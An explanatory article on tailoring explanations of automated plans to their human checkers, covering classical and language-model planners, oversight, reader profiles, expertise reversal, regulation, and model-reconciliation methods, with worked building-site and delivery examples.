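# Fitting explanations of AI task plans to the people who must check them

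## What is a task plan, and why does it need explaining?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A *planner* is a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns a *plan*, which is a sequence or schedule of actions meant to reach the goal. Researchers have applied planners to underwater inspection, voltage control in electricity networks, and dividing work between people and robots. Somebody usually has to accept, change or stop the plan, and that person has rarely built the planner.

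A *plan explanation* is anything that shows the person checking a plan what it does or why the planner chose it. A roboticist and an accountant will probably want different explanations, so researchers have developed ways to fit explanations to their readers, using formal methods or language models. Fitting an explanation to its reader could help them find and correct errors, or it could just leave them more satisfied and more confident. These effects are hard to distinguish with a survey that asks people how well they understood.

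### Two kinds of planner

A classical planner searches a *planning model*, a written description of the starting state, the goal, and each action's conditions, effects and cost. Engineers often write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation from 1998. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) includes a planning model for a vineyard where people and robots share the work. In this model, a worker or robot may move between two places if a path joins them, the worker or robot is at the first, and the second is empty. The move frees the first place, occupies the second and increases the travel total.

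*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a plan using a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that maps each action and state to a next state and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that turns the current state into the goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest cost.

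The second kind of planner is an *agent*, a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Nobody has to write a planning model for it. It works from instructions, documents and images, and it writes its plan as text, usually prose and sometimes code. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's model Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used orbital images and ground-slope data to produce a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres two days later.

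### Why both are hard to follow

The workings of a classical planner are open to inspection, but there can be too much for a person to inspect. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, point out that most planners make each choice by a repeatable mechanism that their programmers understand. Yet for a vineyard problem with only three tasks, nine locations, two workers and two robots, the full model of every choice and chance outcome had about 270 million states and 1.35 billion transitions between them. With ten tasks, the computer ran out of memory. Vázquez and colleagues avoided this by splitting the problem. An ordinary planner first settles who does what and by which route, and a second search then sets how many retries each task gets. That shrank the largest model they had to check for the three-task problem to 398 states, which made checking much easier for the computer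 but did little to help a vineyard manager.

Printing out the search would not help the manager either. Many planners pick the action that most reduces an estimated distance to the goal, and they get the estimate by solving a simplified version of the problem. Fox and colleagues consider these the wrong terms for explaining anything to a person. By a convention that they trace to the planning researcher Drew McDermott, the planning model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning what can be done and never how best to do it. So the reason for preferring one action to another comes from the search and is not written in the model.

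An agent's plan, by contrast, is already in words, but it still needs explaining because the words are the output of a neural network, where the choosing happens. Anthropic introduces its research on the subject by saying that models "talk in words but think in numbers". The essay *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a modern system as having millions of neurons and trillions of connections. Researchers can see all of them, but early hopes of matching one neuron to one concept failed.

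In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models do have one main job after all. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important update but no sign that the problem will soon be solved. Even if we knew what each neuron responds to, we would still have to work out how they combined to put a waypoint on one side of a boulder. If the agent adds a reason to its plan, that reason is more text from the same network, so the reader needs separate grounds for thinking that it reports what determined the choice.

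### Oversight, trust and the form of an explanation

*Oversight* is a person's ability to notice that a plan is wrong, say what is wrong, and change or stop it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone may sense that a schedule is wrong but be unable to identify the bad step, or may find the bad step but have no way to change it.

The Mars drives involved all of this on a small scale. JPL's engineers ran the model's commands through a simulation that checked over 500,000 variables, and they also reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* recounts that ground-level photographs, which the model had not received, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. The change was minor, but sand can strand a rover. An earlier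 one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The engineers made the change because they had a better view of the ground than the model did, and an account of the model's reasoning would probably not have led them to it.

*Calibrated trust* means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting a sound plan, gets less attention but can also do harm. An explanation can raise trust without calibrating it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports user studies in which explanations built from rules or examples often increased people's reliance on a system's predictions even when the predictions were incorrect. Those studies dealt with predictions, whereas a plan gives its reader more to check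 because it has many steps and an order among them. The direct way to test for overreliance on plans is to plant an error in one and count how many readers reject the plan before it runs.

The writer of an explanation can vary its level of detail, tone and structure. *Level of detail* is how many facts about the plan the explanation includes and how finely it divides the steps. *Tone* is how it is worded, such as technical or casual, confident or hedged. *Structure* is its layout, which might be a paragraph, numbered steps, nested steps, a diagram or a dialogue. Tone and structure can change without losing any facts, but cutting detail removes facts, which matters for oversight because the reader may have no way of telling which ones are missing.

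### Describing a plan and explaining a choice

Fox and colleagues separate making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions. In their example from an electricity network, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. A description of the plan would correctly list that step, but an engineer might still wonder what it was for. The step prepared the network for the evening peak, and it had to happen while the load was light because demand at the peak would be too high for anyone to reconfigure the network.

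They also work through a case with two simulated rovers, which must sample rock, sample soil and photograph a target. The planner's schedule takes 53 time units and assigns the rock sampling to Rover0. If a user asks why, the answer "So that Rover0 can transmit the rock data later" is true but useless, because the user can already see that in the schedule. The user more likely wants to know why the planner chose Rover0 rather than Rover1. This is a *contrastive question* ("why this rather than that?"), and Chakraborti and colleagues call the rejected alternative the foil. In their account, a good answer lets the user verify either that the foil would not solve the problem as posed or that it would be no better than the planner's plan.

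To answer the question, Fox and colleagues removed Rover0's sampling action and ran the planner again. In the new plan, Rover1 did everything, and the plan took 63 units, ten more than the original. They then required Rover0 to act somewhere in the plan, and the planner merely added a pointless drive. Re-planning showed that the alternative was worse, but not why. The reason lay in the constraints of the problem. Rover0 cannot reach the soil site, and only Rover1 carries a camera suited to the target, so the rock sample is the only job Rover0 can do.

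Calling one plan "better" than another also requires a measure, because a plan may take longer but cost less. If the user is thinking of money and the planner was minimising time, the explanation should include this difference.

Some working tools now offer contrastive explanations, which show why a system chose one option over another. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a web interface where users select contrastive questions and see the alternative plan beside the original. According to NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the rover's drivers use a visualisation that shows why its onboard navigation chose one path over others.

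### A building site with three robots and one worker

A small mission shows what a missing fact can do to a reader's judgement. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, take it from an industrial partner and use it to try out a system that adapts explanations to each reader. Three robots and one human worker have to fit out part of an office building with ten rooms, A to J. There are four kinds of task:

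- foundation preparation in rooms F and G, for robots
- electrical installation in room H, for the worker
- plumbing in rooms D and E, for either robot r1 or the worker, h1
- finishing work in rooms I and J, for a robot

Each move between connected rooms uses 10 units of a resource such as energy or time. A failed task can be retried a limited number of times. The plan must use as few units as possible while keeping at least a 95% chance of completing the whole mission.

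Plumbing is the only task that a robot and the worker could both do. Suppose the planner gives it to r1, and a site manager receives a short explanation that lists costs and success rates but doesn't mention retries. The robot succeeds 95% of the time and the worker 98%, so the worker looks safer. The robot's chance of succeeding in both rooms appears to be 0.95², or 0.9025, which is below the 95% that the mission requires, while the worker's is 0.98², or 0.9604. Moving the plumbing to the worker would seem like good oversight.

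The table adds the retries. The first three rows are figures from Vázquez and colleagues. The last two are illustrative calculations based on those figures, not results they report.

| Plumbing in one room | Robot r1 | Worker h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 5 | 10 |
| Success on one attempt | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Retries allowed | 2 | 1 |
| Success with all retries | 1 − 0.05³ ≈ 0.9999 | 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996 |
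| Expected cost, without travel | about 5.3 | 10.2 |

The robot is now more reliable than the worker, failing about once in 8,000 rooms compared with once in 2,500, and the worker costs nearly twice as much. With full retries for every task, the whole mission succeeds with a probability of about 0.9997 if the robot does the plumbing and 0.9992 if the worker does. Both are far above 95%, so the project would still be very likely to succeed with the manager's change. But the change would replace a sound plan with one that is slightly riskier and, excluding travel, more expensive.

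The calculation assumes that the plan includes every permitted retry, but the planner's second search may include fewer. With a single retry, the robot would reach only 0.9975, below the worker's figure. If the limit counts all attempts rather than only retries, the figures become 0.9975 for the robot and 0.98 for the worker, so the robot stays ahead. The calculation also leaves out travel, which affects the cost comparison because one extra move by the robot would cancel its saving on a room.

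The comparison depends most on the assumption, also used in the planner's model, that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success each time. But some plumbing failures, such as those caused by a wrong part, would happen again on a second try. If one failure in a hundred were of that kind, for both the robot and the worker, the worker would again be slightly safer. So the retry figures would stop the manager from overruling the plan for a bad reason, and would also give an experienced plumber something specific to dispute.

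None of this shows why the planner chose r1. Vázquez and colleagues ran the mission on their 2025 planner, whose first stage assigns tasks to keep travel short and uses success rates only to rule out anyone below a set minimum. The planner may therefore have chosen the robot over the worker because the robot's route was shorter. The success rates would support that choice without being the reason for it, and they would still support it if a blocked corridor lengthened the robot's route and the reason no longer held.

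## Who needs a plan explained, and what must each person be able to do with it?

Some researchers sort the readers of plan explanations by what they know. Others, including Chakraborti and colleagues, sort them by what they do with the planner. An *end user* works with the finished plan, perhaps as a robot's teammate or as a manager who uses the planner to make decisions. A *domain designer* supplies the planning model. On the building site, this would be whoever wrote down that the plumbing robot succeeds 95% of the time. An *algorithm designer* develops the search procedure. The two designers are usually different people and may share no expertise.

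| Reader | Decision | Error this reader is best placed to catch |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Whether to accept, change or stop this plan | The plan pursues something the user doesn't want, or ranks costs wrongly |
| Domain designer | Whether to correct the planning model | A fact in the model is false or missing |
| Algorithm designer | Whether to repair the planner | The search missed a better plan, or returned one that breaks the model's rules |

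People in the wrong role can easily miss these errors. If a planner overlooks a better plan, the one it returns still reaches the goal and every step in it is allowed, so the end user sees nothing wrong. An algorithm designer can confirm that the search was flawless without learning whether the 95% is true, because that figure is an input to the search. Even with correct facts and a perfect search, a plan can minimise the wrong thing.

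The three readers also need different material. In Chakraborti and colleagues' scheme, only the algorithm designer has much use for an account of the search, such as an interactive display of the options the planner tried. End users and domain designers do better with explanations based on the planning model. End users may also need to know where their understanding of the task differs from the model, which requires working out what they believe. This isn't necessary for domain designers, because the model already represents their understanding of the task.

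Missing facts can prevent a planner from finding a plan. Vázquez and colleagues had three language models turn written descriptions of 20 variants of the building site into input for a planner. Every file was in the right format, but the planner found plans for only 4 of the 20 variants using GPT-5's files and only 4 using Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers traced the failures to incomplete descriptions. In one variant, for example, nobody on the site was able to do the finishing work.

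The third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced files that led to plans for all 20. This might be the most worrying result, even though it looks like the best. If all three models worked from the same descriptions, either DeepSeek added abilities that nobody had stated or the other two models lost some. Vázquez and colleagues inspected the files and found that the relevant information had survived, so it is more likely that DeepSeek added abilities. When a planner returns no plan, somebody is at least alerted to the gap, but a plan that relies on an invented ability looks normal until it reaches a person who knows what the robots can do.

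### Three versions of the building-site plan

Vázquez and colleagues sort readers into three profiles by knowledge. The first is the expert in AI planning and robotics, who, according to their instructions to the language model, has a deep understanding of optimisation and probability. The second is the domain expert, by which they mean someone in finance or administration who cares about cost and high-level risk. The third is the non-expert or end user, who has little technical knowledge and needs analogies and simple terms.

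Suppose the plan for the ten-room site gives both foundation jobs to robot r2, both plumbing jobs to robot r1, the wiring to the worker and the finishing to robot r3. The illustrative versions below show how this plan might read for each profile, with totals calculated from Vázquez and colleagues' figures.

- For a planning expert: "The plan minimises expected cost, subject to a success probability of at least 0.95. It assigns foundations (F, G) to r2, wiring (H) to h1, plumbing (D, E) to r1 and finishing (I, J) to r3. Expected task cost is 24.9 before travel, and success probability is 0.9997, assuming full retries and independent attempts."
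- For a domain expert: "The work should cost about 25 units, plus 10 for each move between rooms. Using the robot for plumbing saves about 10 units compared with using the worker, before travel. The chance that the job fails is about 3 in 10,000."
- For a non-expert: "Robots will lay the foundations, plumb rooms D and E, and finish rooms I and J, while the worker wires room H. If a robot gets something wrong it can try again, like redoing a crooked shelf, so the job is very likely to get done."

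The planning expert can dispute the word "minimises", because this planner settles assignments before retries and so can miss the best combination. The expert can also question whether the attempts are independent. But the 0.95 behind the plumbing figure looks as reliable as any other number, and a roboticist may not know how often this robot fails on old pipes.

An accountant reading the second version is better able to catch a wrong cost. Suppose the model left out the robot's hire charge. The saving on plumbing disappears if the robot's true cost per attempt exceeds about 9.7 units, nearly double the 5 in the model. The accountant may well know the hire charge, and the claimed saving of 10 units gives them a reason to check it. This version doesn't mention retries or say which rooms the robots will be in, so it gives little help to anyone looking for a fault in the search or a clash with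 other work on the site.

The third version has the fewest facts but is the most likely to bring out a wrong preference. A worker who reads it can see that they have one job while a robot has two, and might offer to take one of the plumbing jobs. In Vázquez and colleagues' figures, wiring takes the worker 25 units of time, and plumbing a room takes the worker 35 and the robot 40. Under the plan, the robot finishes plumbing after 80 units. If the worker plumbed one of the rooms after the wiring, everything could be done in 60, ignoring travel, retries and any waiting between tasks. The change would add about 5 units of cost before travel. A manager facing a deadline might accept that, but the planner was not set up to save time. None of the three versions gives durations, so a worker who suggested the change couldn't show how much time it would save.

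So a sensible profile can still leave out a fact its reader would have used. The instructions for domain experts focus on cost and risk, which is usually reasonable for an accountant. That focus would be a bad choice if only the accountant knew about a penalty for finishing late, because the explanation could leave out the finish time.

### Cognitive load and expertise reversal

The usual argument against giving everyone the full explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which concerns the demands that a task makes on working memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about and can handle only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has no such limit, and it lets people bundle many details into a single familiar item. A planning expert may take in "minimise cost subject to 0.95" as one idea, while an accountant has to assemble it from several.

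The theory predicts that novices benefit from added guidance, which substitutes for knowledge they lack. Experts must compare the guidance with what they already know, which uses some of the same limited capacity. Guidance that helps novices can therefore hinder experts, which psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*.

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews the early evidence, including a 1998 experiment with trainees who were learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them, while others studied the diagrams alone. Among 17 novices, those with the text scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a test of finding faults in circuits. Among 30 more experienced trainees, those with the text scored 0.88 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, this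 puts the average experienced trainee who had the text at about the 19th percentile of those who did without it. On a test of operation and troubleshooting, novices with the text scored 1.67 standard deviations higher, while experienced trainees with it scored 0.44 lower. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but the same reversal appears in many of the studies Kalyuga reviews.

Later work disagrees on how well established the expertise reversal effect is. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a 2026 study of primary school pupils, describes the findings as contradictory and cites research in which worked examples were particularly good at teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more. *Evidence-based teaching*, a 2026 article on medical education, treats the effect as established and concludes that cognitive load theory's predictions hold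 mainly for learners with little prior knowledge.

### How far this carries over to checking plans

Some details in Kalyuga's review suggest the effect would be weaker for plans. In a chemistry simulation for middle-school pupils, added pictures helped novices and hindered more knowledgeable pupils when the material involved two quantities at a time. With three quantities, the pictures helped both groups. Many plans are at least that complicated, so even experts may benefit from added help.

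Another study added explanations to a science text. Readers with little background knowledge benefited, but knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser text on questions that required inference or problem-solving. Both groups did better with the fuller text on questions about its contents. If plan explanations work the same way, experts given a longer explanation could score higher on a quiz about its contents even when the added length made them worse at drawing conclusions from it.

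Checking also differs from learning. The trainees were studying correct material, so comparing it with what they already knew was wasted effort. For someone checking a plan, that comparison is most of the job. If a plan assumes that the robot succeeds 95% of the time, a plumber who has watched it fail one time in five can catch the error only if the explanation includes the 95% figure. Leaving the figure out because plumbers already know how well the robot works would make the explanation easier to read but useless for checking this assumption.

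Studies of AI explanations often find the opposite of expertise reversal. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. It also cites a study in which people new to AI benefited less but were more prone to "illusory satisfaction". In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices likewise rated explanations more highly than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The experts were more critical of missing detail.

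*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) directly measured how well people spotted defects in a manufacturing task. The same explanations helped experts and non-experts by similar amounts, raising accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for factory experts and 6.3 for non-experts recruited online. The accuracy measure gave equal weight to defective and sound items.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a result that leans the other way. Among people working alongside an AI agent, the 14 who received no explanations scored 125.0 on average, compared with 114.2 for the 24 who received them. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.087), but the paper notes that it is in the same direction as earlier work by Paleja and colleagues, who found that explanations can make experts perform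 worse.

These findings may be compatible because the explanations contained different kinds of information. The wiring text repeated what experienced trainees already knew. An explanation of an AI system's output can give an expert new information about what the system did in this case, and the expert has the background to use it. If that is right, a plan explanation for an expert can safely leave out general teaching, such as what a success probability is. It should keep the facts specific to the plan, including those the expert might be able to contradict. This is an inference from studies of other tasks.

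Layout can partly solve this problem. Kalyuga describes experiments in which schoolchildren understood a text better when definitions appeared directly above the hard words, while university students did better with a separate glossary at the end. A plan explanation could place definitions of technical terms in the same way, so that experts can skip the definitions without missing any facts about the plan.

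### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act addresses these questions in two articles, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 concerns the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

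Article 14 requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system allow the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A plan's reader should be able to do roughly the same things.

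A building-site planner may or may not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. A planner that used a worker's own record of failed jobs would be closer to this use than one that used an average for the trade.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied both articles to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI within certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so companies should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on them.

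Neither article sets out separate explanations for experts and non-experts. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, does have separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can therefore be quite transparent to its users and opaque to an investigator. On the users' scale, the lower levels require documentation and training material, and higher ones require answers on demand about what the system just did or would do. The top level requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs.

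Accident investigators are also worth adding to the list of readers. If the plumbing robot floods room D, an investigator will want to know which success rate the planner used that day and who approved the plan. None of the three versions above would help much with that.

### Do job titles predict what people know?

A serious objection to profiles is that they don't capture what people know very well. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that a small set of roles such as "ML expert" and "non-expert" loses information about what people actually know. It separates formal knowledge, such as training in a subject, from instrumental and personal knowledge, which includes a patient's experience of their own illness. Vázquez and colleagues use "domain expert" for people in finance and administration, so a plumber with twenty years' experience would probably be classed as a non-expert and given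 an analogy instead of the success rate, even though the plumber is the best person to dispute that rate.

The research on expertise reversal also gives little support for sorting people by job title. Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in a specific class of tasks, and says that even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. A robotics professor who has never seen this planner's output may be a novice at reading it.

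People's purpose in seeking an explanation can also matter more than who they are. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) put the reader's purpose first in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, and list several that a single domain expert might have, such as understanding how a system normally behaves, learning from an unexpected result or deciding what to do next. For example, an accountant may want a total for the budget on Monday and the cause of an overspend on Friday.

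A profile is only a starting guess. A system has to show a new user something, and a job title is easy to ask for and probably better than nothing. The system then needs to correct the guess, and the education research suggests how. In one experiment that Kalyuga describes, a quick test sorted high-school students by their knowledge of coordinate geometry before they studied it. A planner could do something similar by asking the reader how a second attempt changes the robot's chance of success.

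Vázquez and colleagues' system revises its guesses using records of which explanations people accept and reject, but it pools those records by profile. If the plumber rejects the crooked-shelf analogy, the system becomes a little less likely to use that style with any non-expert, and it still classifies the plumber as a non-expert.

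## How can a planner work out which facts a user needs?

A classical planner's model lists every fact the plan depends on. If the system also had a list of the user's beliefs about the task, it could compare the two and pick out the facts that would change the user's judgement of the plan. This would be more precise than inferring what the user knows from their job title. Researchers have built several explanation methods on this comparison, which differ mainly in how much the system has to know about the user beforehand.

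### Model reconciliation

*Model reconciliation* means explaining a plan by telling the user the facts on which their picture of the task differs from the planner's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it using two models. Mᴿ is the planner's model (R for robot), and Mᴴ is the system's version of the human user's model. Both are planning models, which the method treats as sets of single facts. A plan π that is the cheapest in the planner's model needs explaining if it isn't the cheapest in the user's:

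C(π, Mᴴ) > C(best plan in Mᴴ)

C stands for cost, which counts as infinite if the plan wouldn't work in that model. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, each adding or removing one fact. The system looks for the smallest set that makes π the best plan in the user's model too.

Suppose a depot has to get a load to a shop across a river (all figures are invented). The small truck needs two trips over the bridge, which takes 20 minutes each way, so it would finish in 60 minutes after crossing, returning and crossing again. The large truck could take everything at once, but it is too heavy for the bridge and would need 75 minutes on the ring road, including 25 minutes of delay from roadworks. The planner picks the small truck.

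The user doesn't know that the bridge has a weight limit. They also haven't heard about the roadworks or about a new toll on the ring road. The system would proceed like this:

1. It finds the best plan in the user's model, which is to send the large truck over the bridge in 20 minutes. That beats 60, so the plan needs explaining.
2. It lists the differences between the models, which are the weight limit, the roadworks and the toll.
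3. It tries each correction alone and solves the problem again. Adding the weight limit forces the large truck onto the ring road, but the user thinks that takes only 50 minutes, which still beats 60. Adding only the roadworks or only the toll leaves the bridge open to the large truck.
4. It tries pairs. With the weight limit and the roadworks, the large truck needs 75 minutes, and the planner's plan becomes the best one in the user's model. The search stops.

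The user then reads something like "The large truck is too heavy for the bridge, and roadworks have slowed the ring road to 75 minutes." The toll doesn't affect the time, so the explanation omits it. If the user had already known about the roadworks, the explanation would have needed only the weight limit.

The example also shows why ruling out the user's own idea may not be enough to explain the plan. The weight limit rules out sending the large truck over the bridge, but this user would then wonder why it isn't taking the ring road.

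### Minimal and complete explanations

An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the user's model after the corrections. In the delivery example, the weight limit alone is incomplete, but the weight limit and the roadworks together are complete. The full list of three differences is also complete, but it isn't *minimal*, because the explanation is complete without the toll.

The facts that rule out an alternative often concern actions that the planner decided against. A planner that reports only the differences concerning actions in its plan would leave these facts out. It would tell the user about the weight limit, because the plan uses the bridge, but not about the roadworks, because the plan never uses the ring road.

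Even a complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. One action, "tuck", does both. A user who doesn't know any of this will think "tuck" is a wasted step until they are told that moving requires a tucked arm. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because they still think "tuck" only moves the arm. An explanation is *monotonic* if no further true fact about the model can invalidate it. In this example, a monotonic explanation would tell the user that moving requires a lowered torso and that "tuck" lowers it.

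In tests, minimal explanations left out many more facts on some tasks than on others. For four problems with a simulated rover, the two models differed in ten facts, and one or two of these were enough for a complete explanation. For four package-delivery problems, the models differed in five facts, and a complete explanation needed four or all five.

The search can also be slow, because the system may have to solve a new planning problem for every combination of corrections, and ten differences give 1,024 combinations. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with checks that need less computation, but on two of the delivery problems it returned three facts when the smallest complete explanation had five. Those two explanations must have been incomplete, and the user could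 not have known this from reading them.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the approach on people in a 2018 follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first experiment, 22 people had to justify a search-and-rescue robot's route to a teammate with an out-of-date map. Those who could explain it however they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal complete explanations. So people can produce minimal explanations but don't seem to do so by default, at least when the list of differences is short.

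In the second experiment, 27 people acted as the robot's commander and judged whether each route was the best one or merely workable. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. Every route worked, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanations would help people catch one that didn't. Most participants said their trust in the robot grew during the study.

### When the user's picture is coarser than the planner's

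Basic model reconciliation requires the planner to know the user's whole model. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) assume only that the user has an *abstraction* of the planner's model, which is a simplified version that leaves out some conditions or quantities. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the abstraction, but so do some plans that wouldn't work in reality. A user with such a model is therefore too optimistic about what is possible.

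Sreedharan and colleagues arrange the abstractions in a *lattice*, a network with the planner's full model at the bottom. Each step up removes one proposition, a statement that can be true or false, such as "the battery is above 75%". The top model lacks every proposition the user might not know. With n such propositions, a complete lattice has 2ⁿ models.

Suppose the depot's user may not know the bridge's weight limit, the driver's maximum hours or the shop's closing time. That gives eight possible models of what the user knows, and the system cannot tell which is the user's. Then the user asks, "Why not send the large truck over the bridge?" Sending it that way would work only in the four models that lack the weight limit, so the user's model must be one of those.

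The system next takes the most simplified model the user could still have, which here lacks all three facts, and looks for the smallest set of propositions to restore so that the user's suggestion fails. Restoring the weight limit is enough, even for a user who already knew the driver's hours and the closing time, because adding conditions can't make the crossing possible. So the system can answer the question without finding out exactly where the user is in the lattice.

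This can save a lot of reading. In tests on a planetary rover problem, refuting one suggestion took an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, while restoring everything the user might have lacked would have taken about 169. Several suggestions at once are harder to refute, because finding the smallest set of facts that defeats all of them is *NP-complete*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also tried a greedy method, which repeatedly restores the proposition that refutes the most remaining suggestions relative to the burden it adds to the explanation. With four suggestions on the rover problem, this took 49 seconds instead of 204, and the explanations were only about 5% more burdensome.

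The user's question can also indicate how much detail to give, without anyone having to classify the user beforehand. In one demonstration, a robot putting away groceries asks a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't do it itself and is told that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom and is told that the arm would hit the table.

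The lattice has two important limits. First, it can represent a user whose picture of the task is vague but not one whose picture is wrong, such as somebody who thinks that the bridge has collapsed. Second, the method refutes a suggestion by showing that it can't be carried out, so it can't be used to answer someone who suggests sending the large truck round the ring road, which would work but take longer.

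*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* also describes another way to deal with uncertainty, in which the planner lists several models the user might have and finds one explanation that works for all of them. The explanation has to cover what a user with any of these models would need, so it tends to get longer as the planner becomes less certain.

### Using the words a user knows

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, point out a dilemma for any system that needs a model of its user. If the model includes guesses, some will be wrong, and the explanation may not make sense to the user. Including only what the system is sure of leaves the model nearly empty and makes the explanation far too long. They propose using a list of the task-related words the user knows, which is easier to get, plus any of the user's beliefs that the system is confident about.

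Their method then removes unfamiliar words by an operation called *forgetting*, which combines the statements that contain a word so that the word drops out. Here is an illustration for the depot:

- The bridge is on the council's list of weak bridges.
- The large truck has three axles.
- Trucks with three axles are Category C vehicles.
- Category C vehicles may not cross bridges on the list.

If the user doesn't know the term "Category C", the system merges the last two statements into "Trucks with three axles may not cross bridges on the list." This shortens the explanation from four statements to three, and it still follows that the large truck can't cross. The system removes only as many terms as it needs to get the explanation under a length limit. If it removed every term it could, the explanation might shrink to "The truck can't cross because the truck can't cross."

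Forgetting keeps the conclusion but can hide a step that somebody might have challenged. Suppose the depot's mechanic knows that this truck is exempt from Category C. The mechanic would probably recognise the mistake in the four-statement version, but may have no reason to question the rule about axles in the shorter version.

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested personalised explanations on 120 people who had to make sense of a robot's behaviour. They replaced some words in the explanations with Greek letters and told each group what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half the people received explanations that used only the letters they had learned, and the other half the standard version. For people who knew one or two letters, the personalised explanations got higher ratings on all seven questions about understanding and satisfaction. For people who knew three, the difference was statistically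 significant on only three questions.

This test is easy to pass, because almost anyone would prefer a text without undefined symbols. The study also measured only how well people felt they understood. Participants who knew one letter rated their ability to explain the robot's behaviour to someone else at 3.95 out of 5 with the personalised version and 2.10 with the standard one, but the study did not test whether they could.

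### Finding the detail that makes one plan better

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, start from the user's question rather than the user's beliefs. Re-planning, as Fox and colleagues used it with their two rovers, shows that an alternative is worse but not why. To find the reason, Krarup and colleagues' system solves the original problem and then solves it again with the user's alternative as a requirement. It then removes details from both versions until it finds a cause of the difference, which is a detail whose removal makes the two best plans equally good.

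Two measures grade each candidate. Let π be the best plan for the original problem and πᶜ the best plan under the user's constraint. Let πₐ and πₐᶜ be the corresponding plans after the system has removed some detail. M is a plan's cost, and D is the difference in cost between two plans. Then:

Convergence = 1 − D(πₐ, πₐᶜ) / D(π, πᶜ)

Perturbation = D(π, πₐ) / M(π)

*Convergence* is the share of the difference in quality between the plans that disappears when a detail is removed from the problem. *Perturbation* is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) consider a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0 the most suitable combination, because the detail then accounts for the whole difference and removing it doesn't alter the problem the user asked about.

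To apply this to the bridge, suppose the load is now small enough for either truck. The small truck takes 20 minutes over the bridge. The user asks, "Why not the large truck?" The large truck would take 75 minutes on the ring road, which is 55 minutes longer. The table uses these invented figures.

| Detail removed | Best plan, any truck | Best plan, large truck | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
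| Weight limit on the bridge | 20 | 20 | 1 − 0/55 = 1 | 0/20 = 0 |
| All driving times | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0/55 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |
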